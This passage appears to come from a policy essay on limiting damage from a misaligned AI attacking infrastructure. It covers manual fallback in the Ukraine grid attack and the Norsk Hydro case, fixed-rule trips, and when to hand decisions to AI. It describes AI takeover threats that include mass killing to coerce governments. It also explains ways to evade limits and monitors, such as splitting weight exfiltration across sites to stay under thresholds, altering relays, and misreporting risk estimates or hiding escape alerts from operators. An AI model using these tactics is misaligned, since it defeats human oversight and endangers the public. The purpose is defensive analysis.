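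In attacks like these, physical delay works against the defenders, because they have to wait for replacement equipment to be manufactured. Thinking faster wouldn't help an AI shorten that process, but the AI only has to break the equipment. Suppose an attack ruins 40 large transformers in an afternoon, and factories can deliver five a month. The last customers would wait eight months for a replacement. If the power companies had 30 spares in storage, the longest wait would be two months.

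| Harm | What people can do by hand afterwards | What they can't get back |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Change passwords and warn the victims | The secrets |
| Data destruction | Work on paper and restore offline backups | Anything newer than the last backup |
| Disrupted payments | Use cash and keep paper records of debts | Most of the usual speed and volume |
| Misused machinery | Disconnect it and operate it on site | Lives, and ruined machines until replacements arrive |

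### Preventing a takeover without preventing the damage

People could stop an AI from taking control and still suffer terrible harm. Suppose an AI gets into the computers that control the chemicals at waterworks in 50 cities and poisons the water. Two hours later, staff find the data centre where it is running and cut the power. There are no other copies, so the AI can no longer take control, but people have already been drinking the poisoned water.

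Defenders can't meet Schwartau's condition in such a case, because the delay time is close to zero. The damage then depends on how long people take to detect the attack, respond to it and restore service. Suppose a blackout costs $10 million an hour and the power company needs ten days to rebuild its computers. If crews can't restore power without the computers, the blackout costs $2.4 billion. If they can restore it by hand in six hours, the blackout costs $60 million.

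Manual fallback means running a service by hand when its computers can't be trusted. It lets people limit damage they were too slow to prevent.

A misaligned AI could do more damage through computers than human attackers have. Lohn notes that many scholars consider the effects of past cyberattacks small and reversible, but human attackers have had limited staff and often wanted money or information. An AI could run many copies of itself and attack many places at once.

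### Frightening people into submission

Serious damage could also help an AI take control later. The Effective Altruism Forum response to RAND describes an AI that kills 1% of the world's population to frighten everyone else into submission. The response calls this threat model overly simple, but it exposes a weakness in defending chokepoints. If the government gave in and ordered the technician with the key to the generator room to obey the AI, the technician might unlock the door.

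One per cent of the world's population is about 80 million people. Suppose governments believe they have a 95% chance of shutting the AI down before it can kill another 80 million. If they refuse its demands, they can expect about 4 million more deaths, a risk they might accept to avoid permanent rule by the AI. If they think their chance is only 10%, the expected number rises to 72 million, and many leaders would probably give in.

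The threat therefore depends on whether the AI can survive after revealing itself. If it runs in a few known buildings, people can respond to the first attack by switching it off, but if its copies have spread, a partial shutdown may provoke another attack.

People also have to believe that obedience will protect them. If they expect the AI to kill them anyway, they have no reason to give it what it wants. It could make its offer more believable by using a harm it can stop, such as keeping a country's electricity off until the government agrees to its terms.

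Manual fallback helps against that kind of threat, because a government is less likely to surrender over a blackout if crews can restore power the same day. But running the power grid by hand does nothing against a nuclear or biological weapon, and those are more plausible ways to kill 80 million people.

### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

The best-documented use of manual fallback against a cyberattack comes from Ukraine. On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an official American account based on interviews with staff, says the attacks came within 30 minutes of each other and that "multiple external humans" remotely opened circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines. The US government later attributed the attack to Russian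 state hackers.

At one company, Kyivoblenergo, the attackers disconnected 30 substations for three hours, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). Some customers had no electricity for up to six hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators want to go low-tech to improve electrical grid security* (2017). Switching to manual operation let the companies restore power without waiting to repair their control systems.

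The attackers had tried to make recovery harder. They wiped computers, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, and ruined devices that carried commands to the substations by corrupting their built-in software. At one company, they flooded the call centre with thousands of calls so that customers couldn't report outages. Two months later, all three companies were still running under constraints, though their customers had electricity.

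The quick recovery required breakers that still worked by hand and people who knew how to operate them. Getting back to normal also required replacing the ruined devices. SANS and E-ISAC advise power companies to work out how many spares they need, arrange to borrow from others, and rehearse cutting off remote access. If a company can't replace everything quickly, it should be able to run parts of its grid as separate islands.

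The attackers caused the blackout in minutes, but they may have been inside the companies' networks for six months or more. Someone monitoring the networks might have caught them in that time. Judging by AISI's tests, an AI attacker might leave defenders hours instead of months to detect it.

### Making aluminium with pen and paper

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with 35,000 employees in 40 countries, had to work by hand for much longer. On 19 March 2019, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money) spread through its computers. According to Microsoft, production lines stopped at some of its 170 plants, while other plants switched to manual operation. The attack had begun three months earlier, when an employee opened an infected email.

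Hydro shut down its network links and servers. It told Havtil, a Norwegian safety regulator, that most factories could keep working because their machinery didn't depend directly on the company's main computer system. But the factories couldn't continue for long without customer lists and order books. Staff pulled old manuals out of filing cabinets and called in retired colleagues.

At one plant, employees used old computers they had found in storage to print each order. They bought nearly all the printers and paper at a local shop. Salespeople put on safety gear and carried the orders to the factory floor, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*.

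These methods worked better in some parts of the company than in others. After a week, two of Hydro's five business areas were running normally and two more were keeping up production with extra manual work, according to Norsk Hydro (2019). The fifth, which makes aluminium parts to customers' specifications, was producing at 70 to 80% of its usual rate. It had more than 30,000 customers, so losing the order books probably hurt it more than it would hurt a plant making large amounts of the same metal.

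TIME reports that Hydro tracked manufacturing and finances with pen and paper for about three weeks, and then got back only some of its computers for the most important work. Norsk Hydro's *Cyber-attack on Hydro* estimates the total cost at about 800 million Norwegian kroner, or roughly $90 million at the time. Microsoft puts it at nearly $71 million. The first full week cost 300 to 350 million kroner.

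Ransomware is a small-scale version of coercion by threat. Hydro could refuse to pay because it had backups from which to rebuild its computers and enough manual production to stay in business in the meantime.

### Why an AI could be harder to recover from

People carried out both attacks, and both victims could get outside help because other services were working normally. Hydro's employees used personal phones, sent group texts and bought printers from a shop. They could have done none of this if an AI had also disrupted the phone network and card payments. An AI that can imitate voices might also call the crews and send them to the wrong substations.

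A much larger attack could overwhelm the crews even if they did everything right. Suppose ten crews can each restore one substation an hour. They could restore 30 substations in three hours, but 3,000 would take them twelve and a half days. A power company could normally borrow crews from its neighbours, but they would have none to spare if the AI had attacked them too.

Recovery also assumes that the attacker no longer controls the equipment. CISA recommends that companies plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". Crews would need instruments and switches that the control system can't override. Otherwise, a screen might show a live line as dead, or the AI might reopen a breaker as soon as somebody closed it.

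Some services are also too big to run by hand. If a payment network handles 10 million card payments a day and a clerk can process one a minute, replacing the network would take about 21,000 clerks working eight hours each. Cash would be a better fallback, but only if people and shops already had enough of it.

### How people lose the ability to work by hand

Ukraine's recovery was partly luck, because its power companies hadn't yet got rid of the manual controls that helped restore power. Senator Jim Risch said the country had partly thwarted the attack only because it was less technologically advanced and still relied on people to operate some of its grid (Office of Senator Risch, 2017). But the companies had automated enough for attackers to open breakers remotely, which made them attractive targets.

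A company has good reasons to give up manual operation. Manual switches cost money to maintain, and crews needed only in an emergency look like waste in every year without one. Suppose a power company needs 60 people to run its substations by hand and has 100 who know how. If 8% of them leave each year and it trains no replacements, it will have too few in the seventh year. Nobody will notice while the automatic system still works. The people who remain will also get slower and make more mistakes unless they practise.

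AI could speed up this decline. Jackson warns that if companies redesign a system so that it can't work without AI, they will find it extremely hard to deal with a failure. He wants them to keep alternative communications and the ability to return to older or manual methods, even though this costs more. He argues that emergency services should do the same, because they can't coordinate a response without communications.

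Many companies could lose their systems at once if they all relied on the same AI. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, points out that only a handful of companies build the large models that other industries depend on, so a flaw in one model can spread to the software built on it. If a power company's AI failed, neighbouring power companies might be unable to help because their AI had failed too.

Regular drills would show whether manual fallback still works. A power company could run one substation by hand for a day each month, with a different crew each time and no warning about which equipment would be unavailable. A written plan is much weaker evidence, because the people who wrote it may have forgotten that somebody removed a switch.

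### Preparing to absorb damage

Jackson argues that preventing AI accidents is necessary but not enough. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems with many interacting parts and little time to correct mistakes. Adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to such systems should make these accidents more common.

He also thinks resilience could give a country a competitive advantage, which might persuade governments that don't fear a takeover. Suppose AI brings each of two countries $100 billion of benefits a year, but accidents and misuse cost one of them $102 billion, so it loses $2 billion a year. If the other country is better prepared and its costs are 5% lower, it gains about $3 billion a year and could eventually overtake its rival, even if it started using AI later.

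Most of Jackson's measures also work when nobody knows who is responsible for an attack. Stronger infrastructure does too, and Smith and colleagues report that players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted it in place before a crisis.

Frelinger and Mueller apply similar reasoning to rivalry between countries in their "AGI Rideout" strategy, which draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to avoid disaster and keep as many options open as possible, however AI develops. A country that can absorb the first blow has less reason to strike early or to react before it understands what has happened. That ability would also help against a misaligned AI, because officials would be under less pressure to act on the first alarm.

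Neither paper shows that a society could withstand a deliberate attack by a very capable AI. Frelinger and Mueller write about rival states, and Jackson sets the most extreme scenarios aside. Unlike an accident, a deliberate attack can also target the recovery, for example by destroying spare parts, and the attackers in Ukraine did sabotage the recovery.

The most practical objection is that there is too much to protect. The United States counts 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, including water, chemicals and transport, and Lohn says their systems are so complex, varied and numerous that defending them all well is difficult. Companies may also hesitate to pay for protection if a careless supplier could still bring them down. Jackson calls this a weakest-link problem and suggests that companies cooperate or governments take the lead.

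Governments can be slow to do that. After the attack on Ukraine, American senators proposed a bill to study low-tech replacements for some of the automated systems that run the power grid. The Senate passed it in June 2019, three and a half years after the attack, and it covered only a two-year pilot programme, according to Utility Dive. If AI's hacking abilities keep improving as they did in 2026, a defence that takes this long to study will be badly out of date before anyone installs it.

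A government could start by protecting the sites whose failure would kill people soonest. Sites that provide water, electricity for hospitals and emergency communications would be obvious candidates. If keeping trained crews, spare parts and working manual controls at a site cost $1 million a year, protecting 1,000 sites would cost $1 billion a year, compared with $50 billion for 50,000. The same crews and spares would be useful after a storm, even if no AI ever attacked.

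Choosing the sites would still leave a conflict over who can operate them. The Forum author wants fewer people to have access to vital infrastructure controls, so that an AI has fewer people to deceive or threaten. But running services by hand requires many people with access, spread across the country and available at night. Power companies could reduce the danger by giving each crew control of only a few local switches. An AI would then have to deceive or coerce hundreds of crews to black out a country, since each crew could black out only a neighbourhood.

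## Which decisions would still have to be given to AI?

Manual fallback limits the damage after an attack has succeeded, but someone or something still has to decide how to stop an attack in progress. A few of those decisions must be made within minutes or seconds, which is often too fast for people, while others can wait for days. A company that needs an AI for the most urgent decisions can still leave the rest to people.

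Some quick decisions don't need an AI either. A fixed-rule trip is an automatic cut-off that acts when a measurement passes a set limit. The fuse in a plug, for example, melts when too much current flows through it, regardless of who is using the appliance or why.

The table divides defence into six decisions. The times are rough and are based mostly on the data centre example and the 2026 incidents, so another attack could leave people more or less time.

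| Decision | Time available | Cost of acting wrongly | Can people undo it? | Who or what could decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting alerts | Seconds to minutes | A missed attack, or wasted staff time | Yes, if they keep the discarded alerts and look again in time | An AI, with people checking a sample |
| Blocking network traffic | Minutes | Interrupted work | Usually within minutes | A fixed-rule trip, or an AI if no simple limit would catch the attack |
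| Isolating a site | Minutes to hours | Everyone who relies on the site loses service | Usually within hours | A fixed-rule trip or the technician on duty |
| Cutting a site's power | Hours, if the site is already isolated | A longer outage and perhaps lost data | Within hours or days, except for the lost data | A person with permission in advance |
| Naming the attacker | Days or weeks | Retaliation against the wrong country | Often not | People, using evidence that an AI may help to collect |
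| Restoring service | Hours to days | The attacker gets back in | Only partly, because the attacker may do more damage first | People, with an AI helping to check the computers |

Acting early on the first few decisions gives people more time for the others. Once a trip has cut a data centre's network connection, managers can take an hour to decide whether to cut the power too. Waiting still carries some risk, because the AI may control the cooling or other machinery in the building.

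Naming the attacker is the easiest decision to leave to people, because they can disconnect a building before they know who is responsible. An AI could compare the attacker's code with older attacks much faster than people could, but a wrong answer might start a war. Restoring service is less urgent than stopping the attack, but a mistake can undo all the work of stopping it. When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July 2026, agents were back on the internet the next day.

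### Relays that protect the power grid

Power companies have relied for decades on automatic trips that follow fixed rules. In North America, the grid's current alternates at a frequency of 60 cycles a second. If several power stations suddenly fail, the others can't meet demand and the frequency drops. If it drops too far, more power stations disconnect to protect themselves, which makes the shortage worse. To prevent this, automatic switches called relays measure the frequency and cut off some customers so that the rest keep their electricity.

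An older standard from SERC, which oversees grid reliability in the south-eastern United States, required the relays that cut off customers to wait at least six cycles, or a tenth of a second, after the grid's frequency fell to their limit. No operator could assess a failing grid in that time. No limit could be below 58.4 hertz, and successive limits had to be between 0.2 and 0.5 hertz apart. A power company could therefore have cut off one group of customers at 59.3 hertz, a second at 59.0, a third at 58.7 and a fourth at 58.4.

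People have months to debate the rules that relays then carry out faster than a person could. NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, a standard for the north-eastern United States and eastern Canada, requires planners in most of the region to design a system that won't let the frequency stay below 59.5 hertz for more than 30 seconds. Companies have to calculate every year how much demand each group of relays would have cut. At least once every five years, planners have to review the settings that can keep a relay from acting, such as voltage limits.

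### Trading halts and vault locks

American stock markets use fixed limits to give people time to think. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an official guide for investors, all trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. A quicker rule pauses trading in a single share for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a permitted band around its average over the last five minutes and stays there for 15 seconds.

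IFLR's *PRIMER* reports that the market-wide halt was not used between 1997 and 9 March 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic caused a crash, and that it stopped trading again on 12 and 16 March. The halt could be triggered without anyone working out why prices were falling. It stopped trading for 15 minutes, and people used the time to decide what to do next.

A vault's time lock uses a clock inside the door to prevent people from acting too soon. If a bank closes its vault at 6 p.m. on Friday and sets the lock for 62 hours, nobody can open it until 8 a.m. on Monday. Criminals who threaten the manager at home on Saturday gain nothing, because the manager can't open it either. A similar lock would be useful against a very persuasive AI. A waterworks could put one on its chemical controls, so that any large change took effect a day after somebody requested it. But the lock would also delay people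 with a good reason to hurry.

### How attackers can exploit a fixed limit

A relay or a clock has no goals, so an attacker can't persuade it to change sides. But an attacker that knows the limit a device enforces can stay just below it. The market-wide trading halt measures each fall from the previous day's close, so prices could fall 6% a day for five days, or about 27% in total, without triggering it. The 7% and 13% limits also stop applying at 3:25 p.m., so a 15% fall at 3:30 p.m. wouldn't trigger a halt.

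Something similar happened by accident in the stock market. The United States introduced market-wide trading halts in October 1988, but they didn't trigger during the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators then lowered the limits to the present ones, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. In a Federal Register (2011) notice, one exchange said the change would suit "today's faster, more electronic markets". The old limits became outdated as trading got faster, and the same could happen to limits that people set for today's AIs.

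Staying below a limit can still slow an attacker down a lot. Suppose a data centre disconnects automatically if more than 50 gigabytes leave it in an hour. An AI would need 20 hours to copy a terabyte of weights without triggering the disconnection, compared with about 13 minutes over an unrestricted fast connection. That gives staff most of a day to notice. But if the company holds the weights at 20 sites, each with its own 50-gigabyte limit, the AI could send a twentieth of the file from each and finish in an hour, so the company would also need a limit on the total across all sites.

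An attacker can also trigger a trip deliberately. If the data centre serves a hospital, sending 51 gigabytes of meaningless data would cut the hospital off. On a power grid, an AI that controlled several power stations could shut them down and let the relays black out thousands of homes. NERC's continent-wide standard, *PRC-006-5*, requires planners to design for a sudden shortfall of up to 25% of demand. If an attacker caused a 40% shortfall, the relays might not save the rest of the grid.

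It would be even simpler for an AI to change the limit itself. The attackers in Ukraine corrupted the software on substation devices, and an AI could try to do the same to a digital relay. A trip is therefore much more trustworthy if somebody has to visit it to change its settings and it takes its own measurements instead of receiving them over a network.

### Choosing when to cut off a site

Somebody still has to choose the limit, and the comparison is the same as in the earlier example of a $5 million shutdown. If *p* is the probability that an alert is real, *L* the loss that a shutdown would avoid and *C* the cost of the outage, cutting off the site is worthwhile when

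*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

The following figures are invented. Suppose an outage at a group of data centres costs $200 million, and a successful attack would cause a loss of $1 trillion. The shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above

$200 million / $1 trillion = 0.02%,

or one in 5,000. If the shutdown would avoid only half the loss, because copies of the AI are also running elsewhere, the threshold doubles to 0.04%.

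A threshold this low means nearly all shutdowns will be false alarms. Suppose the operators get one alert a week, and each has a 0.1% chance of being real. Every shutdown is a good bet, because it costs $200 million and avoids an average loss of $1 billion. But a year of shutdowns costs $10.4 billion, and there is a 95% chance that none of the 52 alerts was real. By then, customers would be angry and the operators would probably have stopped trusting the monitor. They might raise the threshold to 10%, and would then ignore all of these alerts.

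The operators couldn't learn from experience whether they were right. If each alert had only a 0.001% chance of being real, the shutdowns would be a waste, each costing $200 million to avoid an average loss of $10 million. The chance of a year without a real attack would then be 99.95%, compared with 95% in the first case. Such a year is likely either way, so it would be very little evidence of which case they are in. They would have to estimate the danger from other evidence, such as tests of what the AI can do.

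A short pause, like a trading halt, would make false alarms easier to tolerate. If the operators disconnected the sites for only 15 minutes after each alert, each pause would cost $2 million, and 52 alerts a year would cost $104 million. Pausing works only if the operators can learn something useful in those 15 minutes.

CISA's 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control systems, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, also warns that false alarms from an AI can distract operators, cause unnecessary shutdowns and lead to more human mistakes. It recommends that operators know how often an AI raises a false alarm compared with how often real faults occur. Operators can work this out for worn-out generators, which fail fairly often, but it is much harder for an AI takeover, which has never happened.

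### When people know only what an AI tells them

Even if only a person can operate the switch, an AI may still make part of the decision. Suppose an operator follows the 0.02% rule and relies on an AI to estimate the danger. She shuts the site down if the AI reports a 0.03% chance of an attack and leaves it running if the AI reports 0.01%. She can't check the estimate in the few minutes available, so the AI can get either result by choosing which number to report.

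An AI that sorts alerts has even more influence, because people may never learn about the ones it discards. Suppose it receives 10,000 alerts a day and passes 20 to the staff. The staff could also check 100 of the others at random, and that would soon reveal an AI that was regularly careless. But if a misaligned AI hid a single alert about its own escape, the staff would have about a 1% chance of checking that alert.

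Power companies already have good reasons to want this sort of help. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, explains that machine learning can give operators real-time recommendations and help them make faster decisions at critical moments. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* describes an AI tool for control-room alarms that has funding from the US Department of Energy. An operator facing hundreds of alarms during a storm would probably make better decisions with such tools. But the less time she has, the less she can check their recommendations, so she would depend on them most in emergencies, when a mistake could do the greatest harm.

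*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) discusses a military version of this problem. It argues that people can lose their part in decisions as AI systems change from tools for analysis into systems that direct the work. A commander may still give every order, but the AI may have chosen the targets, predicted the results and left only one option that looks sensible.

### Checking the AI's account

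People can reduce this dependence by getting some of their information from sources other than the AI. A data centre could have an electricity meter connected directly to a dial in the guards' office. If the AI reported that the servers were nearly idle while the dial showed 80 megawatts, the guards would know that something was wrong. CISA's guidance similarly recommends training staff to check an AI's output against vibration, temperature or voltage sensors, or with their own senses.

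Independent sensors help only when an attack changes something they can measure. The meter shows how much electricity the servers use, but not whether they are being used for a customer's work or for an AI's escape plan. An AI could also keep its electricity use normal by replacing one job with another. Sensors are therefore better at protecting a turbine, whose physical behavior changes when something goes wrong, than at revealing what software is being used for.

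The staff could also ask a second AI. Suppose each of two AI advisers misses 10% of attacks and wrongly raises an alarm about 1% of harmless events. If they make their mistakes independently and the staff act whenever either raises an alarm, the staff miss only 1% of attacks, but they act on about 2% of harmless events, twice as many as with one adviser. If both advisers are copies of the same model, they may miss nearly the same attacks, in which case the second adds little protection and gives the staff a false sense of security.

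Taking advice from models built by different companies should help, but they may reach the same wrong conclusion if they read the same falsified records. They might also cooperate against people, a danger raised by Carlsmith's hypothesis that only superintelligent agents could stop one another. When the models disagree, someone still has to choose between them before time runs out.

A site could also shut down by default unless two people confirmed every 12 hours that it was safe to continue. An AI would then gain nothing by cutting the phone lines or confusing the staff, because the site would shut down without their confirmation. But an attacker could cause an outage just by keeping the staff from confirming, and an AI could still try to stay on by sending them a reassuring report.

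Some equipment is also dangerous to switch off, such as the pumps that cool a nuclear reactor, so a safer default is to remove the AI and keep the machine running. CISA recommends setting thresholds in advance for returning industrial equipment to a system without AI, such as a minimum level of AI performance. Operators should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.

### What governments recommend

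Nine agencies from seven countries produced the guidance on industrial control systems, which CISA published in December 2025. They conclude that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, partly because the models sometimes invent plausible but false information. The agencies also worry that when AI directly controls equipment, a problem can get worse before operators know about it, so they want companies to limit such control unless a person is involved.

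They also prefer to keep the AI outside the control network. A power station can send temperature readings to an AI that predicts when a part will fail, without giving the AI a permanent connection back to the machinery. Engineers can then use the prediction to decide whether to stop the generator. An attacker who took over the AI could give the engineers bad advice but couldn't operate the generator through it.

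The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that Australia's cyber agency wrote with agencies from four other countries, covers AI agents more generally. It recommends human approval before an agent takes any high-impact action, such as resetting a system, deleting critical records or sending data out of a network. The people who design or operate the system should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decided this could exempt its own actions.

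The same guidance recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Together, these recommendations suggest that an agent should need a person's approval to gain access, but that a simple rule could remove that access at once. This works well for most office software, where losing access for an hour is only annoying, but it is riskier in a hospital, where an attacker could do harm just by making a useful agent look suspicious.

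Both documents are advice, and CISA's says that following it is voluntary. Neither can remove the conflict between speed and oversight. The Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges that AI agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and CISA's guidance lists autonomous defence among the uses of AI in business networks. A company could therefore keep AI away from the turbine controls and still let it defend the business network against intruders.

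### Decisions that may still need an AI

Sorting alerts is the most obvious candidate. If each alert takes a person one minute, a company with 10,000 alerts a day could employ 21 people to read them all. With a million alerts, it would need about 2,100 people, and the important alert might still wait for hours. Fixed rules can remove many harmless alerts, but they can't detect a new kind of attack that breaks none of the rules.

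The other decision that might have to be given to AI is how to fight an intruder already inside a network. When defenders block one route, a capable attacker tries another, and there may be no single measurement that could set off an automatic trip. No AI was defending the AI Security Institute's simulated network, so that test can't show whether an AI defender would have stopped the two Astra models. OpenAI's automatic stops have a mixed record, since one failed in September 2026.

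The case for letting an AI defend a network alone therefore depends more on people's slowness than on proof that AI does it well. Giving an AI that power is also a much smaller step than releasing a hunter/killer AI across the internet, which Vermeer fears could become a second rogue AI. A company could let its defensive AI disconnect up to 50 of its 5,000 computers for 30 minutes without approval. A separate fixed-rule trip would count the disconnections and block any beyond 50, and the AI could not change the count or delete the records. If the AI made a mistake or changed sides, it could take only 1% of the computers offline at a time.

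A strong attacker might take over the fifty-first computer while the defensive AI waited for permission. The technician on duty could then isolate the whole site, which would be more disruptive but wouldn't require trusting the AI with more power. If the company wanted a higher limit, it would do better to set it before an attack, because during an attack the defensive AI might be the company's main source of advice on whether to raise the limit.
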